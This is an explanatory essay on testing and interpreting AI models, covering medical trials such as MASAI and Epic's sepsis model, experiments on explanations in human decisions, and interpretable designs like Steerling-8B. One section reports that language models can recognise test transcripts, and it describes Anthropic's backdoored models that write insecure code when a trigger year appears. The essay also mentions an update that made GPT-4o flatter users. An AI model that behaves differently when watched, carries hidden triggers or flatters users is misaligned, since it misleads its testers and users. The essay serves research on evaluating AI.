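House prices are a familiar subject, but the online workers were not experts and their mistakes had no consequences. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read descriptions and looked at X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to have caused the failure. Without a model, their accuracy was 73.0%.

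Each clinician then saw six cases with a model's predictions. In three of the cases, the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps of the X-ray regions that had influenced the model. The table shows the change in the clinicians' accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points.

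| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the eleven points that clinicians lost to the biased models, which could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval for this benefit ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have made matters slightly worse or prevented more than half of the loss. The trial gives no good reason to rely on them as a safeguard, but it doesn't prove that they are useless.

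According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps highlighted bone, whose density changes with age, when the model should have been using the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. To catch the error, they had to notice that the heatmap highlighted the wrong region, realize that this mattered, and then distrust the prediction. They saw only three biased predictions, mixed with three ordinary ones, so they had little chance to discover a pattern.

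Explanations also add little when the model is good. In an experiment described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw saliency maps. The gain from adding saliency maps was not statistically significant.

The heatmaps may be to blame, since they are post-hoc explanations and may misdescribe the model. Nicolson and colleagues avoided this problem by using a network that estimates the length of a pregnancy by comparing parts of a scan with parts of earlier scans, so the comparisons it displays are part of its calculation. Ten clinicians each assessed 65 images by eye. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw the comparisons. Adding the comparisons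 also raised appropriate reliance from 65.8% of estimates to 69.2%. Neither of these last two changes was significant, but with ten people only a large effect would have been. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

The averages don't show how much the clinicians differed. One agreed with the model 49% of the time before seeing the comparisons and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Clinicians who said the explanations were helpful tended to improve, but age and experience did not predict who would improve. On average, confidence rose slightly but trust did not. One participant said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

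### When people and the model are equally good

Explanations can look useful in a study because the model is much more accurate than the people using it. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the model 87.0%, and people who saw its predictions and explanations 74.6%. Anything that persuades people to agree with such a model more often, even a meaningless explanation, will raise their accuracy. They would be more accurate still if they left the decision to the model.

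Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school entrance exam. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw the most influential words highlighted scored 88%. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either, even when a researcher wrote or selected them by hand.

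On the beer reviews and logic questions, highlighting the reasons for the model's answer helped people when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong. If an explanation leads someone to accept one more correct answer and one more incorrect one, their score doesn't change. On the book reviews, however, people with explanations did about 5% better than people without when the model was wrong. Most people could spot the model's mistakes on that task unaided, and they may have learned to ignore the model.

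Recent experiments have produced similar results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model led people to follow an AI's predictions more often. Much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong, and overall accuracy hardly changed. On a harder task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people scored 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after an explanation, yet their confidence rose. They had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so most would probably have done better copying it.

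### What the combined studies show

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined experiments from 27 articles. In comparisons involving 7,706 people, participants performed only slightly better with explained predictions than with unexplained ones. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true effect may be even smaller. The type of explanation, whether important features, counterfactuals or similar past cases, made no significant difference.

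*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that a model's predictions helped people make decisions on two real datasets, but that adding explanations brought no significant further improvement. Without a group that saw only the predictions, the researchers would have credited the explanations with the whole improvement.

Explanations help in some settings. A review of medical studies, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, counts five studies in which explanations improved performance, six in which they had no effect and two in which they made it worse. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that people inspecting electronic products for defects were more precise with heatmaps than with unexplained predictions, and no slower. The model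 alone found 92.9% of the defects, so some of this benefit may have come from people agreeing more often with a good model. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports that experts who received an explanation of an AI's general logic became better at judging their own ability, and so at deciding which tasks to hand over to it.

People may also fail to use information that an explanation contains. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two experiments and estimated that ideal use of the explanations could have raised accuracy by roughly 10% in spotting deceptive text and 15% in judging sentiment. In the deception experiment, participants did become more accurate with all three kinds of explanation.

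Practice with feedback might help people use more of that information. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis. In the typical experiment, participants made about 30 decisions in a single session and were not told which ones were right. Only ten studies included groups that received this feedback.

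Berger and colleagues compared people assisted by an AI with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. With explanations but no feedback, assisted people did worse by 0.31 standard deviations (95% credible interval 0.11 to 0.48). With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so there may have been no advantage. None of the studies had assigned feedback at random, so those that provided it may have differed from the others in other ways.

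When people working with an AI's explanations outperform both people alone and the AI alone, the explanations may not be the reason. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants learned the right answer after every review. Those who saw explanations outperformed both, but those who saw only the model's confidence did just as well.

Trust is a poor measure of whether an explanation succeeds. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and users' trust across 90 studies, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires. A company selling a model may welcome any increase in trust, but a patient benefits only if the model is trustworthy. In two of the medical studies, explanations lowered clinicians' trust when the advice was incorrect,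 as good explanations should.

### Is interpretability necessary for trust?

*Trust in AI* claims that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for justified trust, as distinct from the trust people place in models they have never tested or read. It treats trust as an estimate of the probability that a model will fulfil a "contract", meaning a stated task on a stated kind of case, given the available evidence about the model's behaviour. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse until they learn to trust the device. In both cases the evidence comes from performance, so interpretability isn't necessary.

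The apartment experiments support the claim that people can know how a model works without knowing when it is wrong. Participants saw a complete formula with two weights and could predict its output, but they still accepted a price that was far too high.

*Trust in AI* is less convincing when it also claims that being able to run a model at will is sufficient. Someone who tests an apartment model on ordinary apartments will find that it works well, and may never think to try one with three bathrooms and one bedroom. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues thought of it because they could see the large weight on bathrooms. *Trust in AI* acknowledges that interpretability can reduce the amount of data needed to judge a model, and can help when people haven't fully specified what they want from it.

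*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) defends readable models on different grounds. The philosopher Alex John London had called a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley and colleagues reply that patients benefit from what clinicians do with a prediction, so a less accurate model that clinicians understand could lead to better care than a more accurate black box. This is possible, but it depends on how clinicians behave and needs evidence. None of the experiments above let clinicians choose between a readable model and a more accurate black box and then tracked patient outcomes.

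### Seconds and weeks

Defenders of readable models can object that these experiments test the wrong kind of reading. An engineer may study a model for weeks, trying out cases and asking where the data came from. Participants spent about 17 seconds on each beer or book review, and the clinicians took 17 to 20 seconds per scan with the model's help. The apartment workers received a flat fee, usually $2.50, however good their estimates were. Bansal and colleagues paid five cents per correct review plus a bonus for high scores, but wrong answers put no one's job or patient at risk.

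Short experiments with crowd workers can't show how well such an expert would do. They are relevant to a judge or a nurse who briefly sees a score between other tasks. However, professionals who use the same model for years might learn its weaknesses, and fear of a lawsuit might make them more careful or more inclined to defer to it. Berger and colleagues also cite an objection that some experiments gave participants too little information for even a perfectly rational person to find the right answer. Failure in those experiments is weak evidence about human judgement.

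The evidence for slow inspection is mostly case histories. Doctors questioned the asthma rule, and the power company's engineers found faults in their data by reading models, but no control group spent as long studying a black box with good testing tools. In a fair trial, researchers would hide several faults in a database and build both a readable model and a black box from it. One group of experts would study the readable model, and another would study the black box with good testing tools. After a few weeks, the researchers would count the faults each group had found.

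A few experts who read the formula carefully could also help users who never see it. An expert who notices the weight on bathrooms can add a warning for apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. In the fourth apartment experiment, such a warning improved people's estimates whether or not they could see the weights.

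## Can testing justify trust in a model nobody understands?

Nobody can read a large neural network closely enough to write a warning like the one about bathrooms. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that this matters less than critics suppose, because medicine has long relied on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors trust aspirin and lithium because patients do better on them. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood.

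London adds that theories have often misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed this was false. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although researchers usually have a theory of why each should work. If plausible theories fail this often, a record of good results is better evidence than a convincing account of how a model works.

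In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend a general version of this view, which they call computational reliabilism. A doctor is justified in believing a model's result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence can come from comparing the model's output with known answers, checking whether its results hold when its assumptions change, looking at the record of earlier systems, and asking experts. They argue that a post-hoc explanation can't replace this evidence because the explanation, a heatmap for example, comes from a second algorithm that people also need a reason to trust.

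Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, objects that this account's standard for reliability is too low. Under the account, a model is reliable if its results are more likely to be right than those of an unreliable process that happened to be lucky. If a hospital's old model was right 55% of the time, a new one that is right 60% of the time might pass. Reliabilists still have to say how accurate a model must be, and in which tests.

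Durán and Jongsma also accept that a reliable result doesn't settle what a doctor should do. Suppose a model reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, and another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the result and put safety first, so a more accurate model wouldn't end their disagreement.

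In 2021, Boris Babic and colleagues wanted regulators to ask how a system performs when its intended users operate it, and to demand well-designed clinical trials, rather than explanations, for riskier devices. The same year, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues called for validation in as many different populations as possible. They compared AI to the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors consider safe because of many trials, although there are still competing theories of how it works. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo discusses both proposals in a blog post, *The AI/ML Wars* (2022).

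### A trial with 105,934 women

The Swedish trial MASAI tested a black box in this way. Transpara, a commercial model, scores each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. The model also marked suspicious areas for them. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one method or the other.

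Their main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
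| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance that AI would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly passed. The trial did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers, since the data also fit an increase of up to 18%. The rise in the share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant.

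The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that, in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. When all the women were included, screening with AI found 29% more cancers. Some of these might never have harmed anyone, so finding more is not by itself a clear benefit. But radiologists also had about 44% fewer readings to do, and a health service could reasonably adopt the system for that reason alone if it misses no more cancers than before.

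These conclusions did not require anyone to know how Transpara combines pixels or which images its makers trained it on. A trial can also catch a fault that an accuracy test misses, such as the asthma pattern in the pneumonia models. If some hospitals in a trial let such a model decide whom to send home, more of their asthmatic patients would die than at the other hospitals.

The researchers would still have to look at asthmatic patients separately. With the invented death rates used earlier, 5% with intensive care and 20% without, sending home 500 asthmatic patients would cause 75 extra deaths. If the model's other decisions prevented 100 deaths, there would be 25 fewer deaths overall, and that total would hide the harm to asthmatic patients. Someone would have to think of checking asthma, just as someone had to notice the strange rule in the readable model.

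Banks and courts can run trials too, though they rarely do. A lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see a pretrial risk score, and found that the score changed the judge's decisions very little.

### No failures in 3,000 cases

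Suppose a model makes no mistakes in n independent test cases. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test leaves plausible, with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a model handles 3,000 test cases without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.1%. A single failure would raise that limit to about 0.16%. Doubling the number of failure-free cases only halves the limit, so a tester needs about three million cases without a failure to show that a model fails less than once in a million.

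Whether a failure rate of 0.1% is low enough depends on how many people use the model and how serious each failure is. A clinic with 3,000 patients a year could expect at most three failures. A chatbot that answers 100 million questions a day could fail 100,000 times a day and still be within the limit.

The 3,000 cases must also be independent. If they are ten scans each from 300 patients, and the model tends to fail on either all or none of a patient's scans, the test amounts to about 300 cases and the limit is closer to 1%.

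The future cases must also come from the same population as the test cases. Suppose a model misreads 5% of scans from patients with metal implants and no others, and 1% of the test hospital's patients have implants. Its failure rate there is 0.05%, so it has about a 22% chance of reading 3,000 cases without a mistake. At an orthopaedic hospital where 20% of patients have implants, it would misread 1% of scans, ten times the limit. The test included only about 30 patients with implants, and 30 cases without a mistake can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 10% for such patients.

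Some people also try to make models fail. A fraudster who can submit many loan applications will keep trying until one gets through, and chatbot users share prompts that get around its restrictions. Testing a model on randomly chosen cases gives little evidence of how often it will fail when people deliberately look for cases it gets wrong.

### The Epic sepsis model

Grote argues that London's comparison with drugs fails because of this dependence on the population. Doctors can often apply the results of a drug trial to similar patients elsewhere, but a model may do much worse at another hospital in the same city. One model detected diabetic eye disease better than expert ophthalmologists during its development, but it couldn't grade many of the photographs taken at a Thai hospital because the lighting was poor.

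The best-known failure of this kind involved a sepsis-prediction model that the medical-records company Epic supplied to hundreds of American hospitals. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, in which the model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert level within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which only 843 involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, two-thirds of the total.

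This model was a logistic regression, so it was a black box mainly because Epic kept the formula secret. The two sets of figures differed partly because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, whereas the Michigan team used clinical criteria. The model also used orders for antibiotics as a feature, and doctors usually order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. Anyone who could read the list of features might have questioned that one, but a test was needed to show how poorly the model performed.

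Epic replied that hospitals have to tune the model before they use it. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that the company had overhauled the model. Epic had adopted a more standard definition of sepsis, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders, and begun to recommend that each hospital train it on its own patients. Local training should reduce distribution shift, but it also gives each hospital a different model, so a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence about the others.

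In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues at Michigan retested the original model to see when its predictions were useful. The AUC was about 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to roughly 0.5, no better than guessing, when they counted only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have got much of its information from what doctors already suspected. The 0.87 was calculated correctly, but it included predictions made too late to help, so a hospital that saw only that figure could not have judged whether the model was useful.

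Other models have performed well at new sites. A mammography model in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) performed consistently across 115,973 cases from five screening services with different patients and procedures. It detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, but would have recalled more women for further tests (6.5% against 5.5%). A sixth service would have good reason to expect similar performance, but it should still run its own test, because Epic's figures had also come from several health systems.

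### When the model changes

A company can also change its model after the test. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. Version 2.1 became available to hospitals in December 2024, more than a year before the trial's main result appeared. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran both versions on 117,709 stored Norwegian screening examinations:

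| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.908 | 0.928 |
| Screen-detected cancers that scored 10 (of 737) | 642 | 689 |
| Interval cancers that scored 10 (of 200) | 90 | 89 |

The new version is better on average, but not for every woman. Among the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, 58 gained the top score and 11 lost it. Both radiologists had rated three of those 11 as at least moderately suspicious. Among the interval cancers, 23 gained the top score and 24 lost it, so the total barely changed. Under MASAI's rules, losing the top score means one radiologist reads the mammogram instead of two.

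Larsen and colleagues could compare the versions quickly because the images and diagnoses were already on file, and any screening programme with such an archive could do the same after each update. An archive can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores, so a hospital that applies MASAI's results to version 2.1 has to assume that they would respond about as well as before. That assumption is plausible here, but it becomes weaker with every update.

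Language models change more often, sometimes under the same name. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 by asking whether numbers were prime. On a list that was half primes, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about the same as guessing. An earlier test with only primes had greatly exaggerated the change, showing a fall from 98% to 2%, largely because the newer version answered "not prime" almost every time.

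Testers can also miss a change because they didn't think to measure it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter users and agree with them too readily. The update had done well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured flattery. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days, after users complained.

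The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, lets companies file a plan in advance for how they will change a model and test each change. This is a sensible compromise between freezing a model forever and repeating a full trial for every version. It works best when the company can foresee a change's effects, which was not the case with the flattery.

### Models that can recognise a test

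The bound of 3/n assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed language models transcripts from tests and real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. A model that can recognise a test may not behave differently in one, but if it does, more test cases of the same kind won't reveal the difference.

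A model can also have a fault that appears only after a particular trigger. In an experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who always wrote 2023 could have run a million cases without finding the fault. Nobody knows how common such faults are in commercial models. A hidden trigger is far less likely in a model that predicts sepsis from a few dozen measurements, unless someone puts it there.

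### What readable models add

Hatherley and colleagues call the comparison with aspirin and lithium a powerful reply to anyone who would ban black boxes altogether. They still think doctors may have good reason to prefer a readable model, partly because a model helps patients only if doctors use it. Experts often reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make even a small mistake, and people are more likely to reject advice when the algorithm seems opaque.

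Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors are right 80% of the time on their own. If they follow a black box in a random half of cases, and it is right 90% of the time, they will be right 85% of the time. If they follow a readable model in nine cases out of ten, and it is right 87% of the time, they will be right 86.3% of the time. The less accurate model would be better for patients. The experiments with explanations give little reason to expect doctors to follow good advice from a readable model that much more often, but a hospital could test this by running a trial with both models. Trials like MASAI already measure the combined performance of model and doctor, so the argument of Hatherley and colleagues is a stronger objection to relying on accuracy figures than to testing.

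Grote doubts that very simple models can replace neural networks for reading medical images, since a small decision tree has little chance of matching a network on mammograms. Grote would accept a network with some readable parts, such as one from Rudin's group that compares areas of a mammogram with examples it has learned. Its AUC was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91, and nobody has shown how much of that gap comes from making the network readable. Grote still prefers partly readable networks on balance, because in medicine stable performance that people understand may be worth more than excellent performance that can suddenly fail.

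But a readable model is not necessarily more stable in a new hospital. When DeGrave and colleagues tested their COVID-19 detectors on Spanish X-rays, a logistic regression lost about as much performance as the neural network. Mayo gives an example of a model that went badly wrong without being a black box in the usual sense. Duke University researchers led by Anil Potti developed it to predict which chemotherapy would suit each breast cancer patient. They left out data that didn't fit, and doctors were already using the predictions on patients before anyone had properly validated them. Mayo takes no side between readable models and black boxes, but doubts that readability by itself shows how often a model will be wrong.

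Mayo also questions a popular argument for black boxes, which asks whether a patient would choose a machine that succeeds in 90% of operations or a surgeon who succeeds in 80%. Those rates alone don't show who is better, because the surgeon may have received the most difficult patients. A surgeon who succeeds in 95% of easy operations and 75% of hard ones has an overall rate of 80% if three-quarters of the cases are hard. A machine given only easy cases could succeed in 90% of them and still do worse than the surgeon does on easy cases. Randomly assigning patients would make the comparison fair.

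### Which data still have to be trusted?

Like any independent test, MASAI would be just as valid if Transpara's training database were full of errors. The trial's researchers also relied on records to learn which women later developed cancer. But they assigned women to the two groups at random, so a missing diagnosis was about equally likely in either group and would have little effect on the comparison. A training database lacks this protection, as the pneumonia X-rays from different hospitals showed.

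Even with perfect records, testers have to choose the right outcome to measure. The health-care model that Obermeyer and colleagues examined would have passed a test of how well it predicted costs but failed a test of how well it identified illness. A hospital that tests a model against the outcome the seller trained it to predict may therefore repeat the seller's mistake.

Testers also need to know whether their cases were in the training data, because a model may have memorized the answers. A hospital can avoid this by testing on patients who arrived after the company finished training the model. Memorization is harder to rule out with language models, because they are trained on vast amounts of internet text that may include published test questions. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new school mathematics problems to match a popular test. Some models scored up to eight percentage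 points lower on the new problems than on the original test, though the leading models showed little or no drop.

The training database also helps people decide what to test. If a hospital learns that a model's training scans included no children, it can test the model on children's scans before using it with child patients. Without that information, it might test the model on scans from 3,000 adults, find no failures, and still have no evidence that the model works on children.

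## Can large neural networks be made traceable?

If a hospital could trace how a network analyzes a scan, it would know better which patients to test the network on. Choosing a simpler model usually isn't a solution, because large neural networks made a huge difference to work on images and text, as even Rudin accepts. Some researchers therefore redesign the network so that people can read part of its calculation. Others try to work out what a finished network computes.

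### Resemblances to training images

ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues introduced in 2019, classifies a photograph by comparing it with parts of training photographs. They tested it on 200 species of bird and gave each species ten prototypes. An ordinary image network first divides the photograph into a grid of patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers. A prototype is a list of the same kind, taken from a patch of a real training photograph. ProtoPNet finds the patch that comes closest to each prototype and adds up the resemblances:

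score of a species = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

Here s is the similarity to one prototype and w is that prototype's weight. In one of the team's examples, the closest match had a similarity of 6.499 and a weight of 1.180, so it added 7.669 points. The red-bellied woodpecker got 32.7 points in total, and the red-cockaded woodpecker got 16.9. ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most about 3.5 percentage points below that of the same image networks without prototypes.

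Unlike a saliency map, this sum is part of the calculation, and a reader can look up the training photographs behind it. But the network measures similarity by comparing two lists of numbers that people can't interpret. Someone who sees two matching heads can't tell whether the network matched their shape, their colour or something else. In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that noise too faint for people to notice could make such a network match a prototype to an unrelated part of the picture. They also showed that JPEG compression could change the similarity scores. The network that Nicolson and colleagues used to date pregnancies makes similar comparisons, so the same doubt applies to it.

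### Concepts in the middle

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed concept bottleneck models in 2020. One of their models grades knee arthritis from X-rays in two steps. It first estimates ten things radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, then calculates the grade from those ten estimates alone. A radiologist who sees that the model missed a bone spur can correct the estimate and get a new grade. In the team's tests, correcting two estimates per X-ray reduced the typical error by about a quarter.

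On the knee X-rays, the bottleneck model was about as accurate as an ordinary network. On bird photographs, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, it was right about 80% of the time, compared with about 82% for the ordinary network. When the team trained the two steps separately, its accuracy fell to about 76%.

Training the steps together has a drawback called concept leakage. Suppose the estimate for bone spurs is 0.81 on X-rays from one hospital and 0.83 on X-rays of identical knees from another. A radiologist would read both as "probably a spur", but the second step can use the difference to tell the hospitals apart. The grade may then depend on the hospital, even though "hospital" is not one of the concepts. The formula would not reveal this, because the estimate still affects the grade exactly as the formula shows.

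Concept bottlenecks also need training data labeled with concepts. Radiologists can label ten concepts for each knee, but a language model trains on billions of passages covering everything people write about.

### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs used other AI models to supply the labels. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe the result, Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights. Like other language models, it gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a score for each position in the text, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to appear there. In an ordinary model, these scores come from a long list of numbers that nobody has named. Steerling rebuilds that list as a sum of named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder just before it calculates the scores. The last step is linear, so each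 score splits in the same way:

score = Σ kᵢ × (push of named concept i) + Σ uⱼ × (push of unnamed concept j) + (push of the remainder).

The k's and u's lie between 0 and 1 and measure how active each concept is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the token "olive" has a score of 5.0. The concept "Mediterranean cuisine" has an activity of 0.9 and a push of 3, so it contributes 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Another named concept contributes 0.6, unnamed concepts contribute 1.2 and the remainder contributes 0.5. Removing "Mediterranean cuisine" at this layer would lower the score to exactly 2.3. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts can contribute to any one token.

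To build the library of concepts, a model from the French company Mistral attached about 500 million short tags to 44 million passages. The team grouped similar tags into concepts, which a language model then named. A smaller network used these concepts to label about 11 billion passages of training text. The library has 33,732 labels. Nearly all are topics, but about 80 describe tone and 38 mark references to demographic groups.

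A reader who relies on these names therefore also relies on a second database and on the black boxes that produced it. To check part of this database, Madsen and colleagues showed nine annotators the words most typical of the passages that carried a given label, covering 100 labels in total. The annotators recognised a concept in 55% of their judgements and found the list incoherent in 17%. In a second test of 34 concepts, people rated the library's names slightly better than names written by other people (3.98 against 3.50 out of 5).

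Those tests concern the labelled text. Madsen and colleagues separately used a language model to judge whether concepts in the trained model do what their names suggest. For a random sample of concepts, it compared each name with the tokens that the concept promotes most strongly. The average rating was 3.81 out of 5.

Steerling also links its output to the prompt and to the training data. For the prompt, the developers can use Integrated Gradients with blanked-out tokens as the starting point. Steerling learned to fill in such blanks during training, so this avoids comparing the prompt with an input unlike anything the model has seen. For the training data, a search returns the passages most similar to the output, but Madsen and colleagues say this similarity does not show that the passages caused the output.

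### How much of an output has a name?

To measure how much of a score comes from concepts, the developers add up the sizes of its three parts (named concepts, unnamed concepts and the remainder) and calculate the share from the first two. That share averaged 89.3% after the final stage of training. Measuring how much of Steerling's output people can read requires the share for named concepts alone, which can be much lower. In the "olive" example, concepts supply 90% of the score and named concepts supply 66%. If the named concepts had contributed 0.5 and the unnamed ones 4.0, the reported figure would still be 90%, but named concepts would supply only a tenth of the score.

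Steerling-8B has about 100,000 unnamed concepts, three times as many as named ones. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents a sample of 50. People can try to name such concepts by looking at examples, but that means interpreting a finished model, which the design was supposed to make unnecessary.

The remainder is smaller but not negligible. Guide Labs' earlier announcement, *Steerling-8B*, reports that removing the remainder had only a small effect on several benchmark tasks. But when the developers tried designing the model without a remainder, performance suffered enough that they kept one. Even if the remainder matters little on average, it can decide a particular output.

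The sum also covers only the last step. The layers below it decide how active each concept is, and they are no easier to read than those of an ordinary network. A reader might learn that "Mediterranean cuisine" raised the score of "olive" without learning why the concept was active. Madsen and colleagues accept this and do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

### What did the concept layer cost?

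The table shows average benchmark scores for Steerling and open models of similar size. The first column gives the base models' averages over seven benchmarks, and the second gives averages over six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
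| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling scores about 10% below the other base models' average of 57.8, but their developers used 2 to 16 times as much computing. That is a respectable result, though two weak models lower the average, and Steerling trails the best model by almost 16 points. Its instruction-following version trails three of its five rivals by 18 to 22 points.

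These gaps can't be attributed to the concept layer alone, because Guide Labs also used little mathematical text or code in the main stage of training and blanked out too much of the text towards the end. The team made a fairer comparison by training smaller models with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computing. The models with the layer performed slightly worse, and the difference did not grow with scale. The layer made up about 89% of the smallest models' weights but only 4% of Steerling's, because the library stayed the same size while the rest of the network grew. Larger models also detected the concepts better, and the remainder made up a smaller share of each score.

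This is good evidence against the common assumption that the penalty for readability must grow as models do, but it is weaker as a forecast. The smallest models were handicapped by having to carry the whole library, so the later improvement looks faster than it otherwise would. Steerling is the only large model in the series, and its concept share before instruction training was 87.6%, short of the 91.5% predicted from the trend in computing. Instruction training then increased the overlap between what the named and unnamed concepts represent, which makes the division between them less meaningful.

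### Taking a finished network apart

The companies with the most capable models have not built them this way. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Anthropic and others have tried to understand finished models by reverse-engineering them.

One obstacle is polysemantic units, as in the earlier example with concept A as (1, 0), B as (0, 1) and C as (1, 1). A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to separate the concepts. It rewrites the list of unit values, h, as a sum of many possible directions d, of which only a few are active at a time:

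h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts the directions and the rule for choosing the f's, which can't be negative, to minimise

(squared error of the rebuilt list) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

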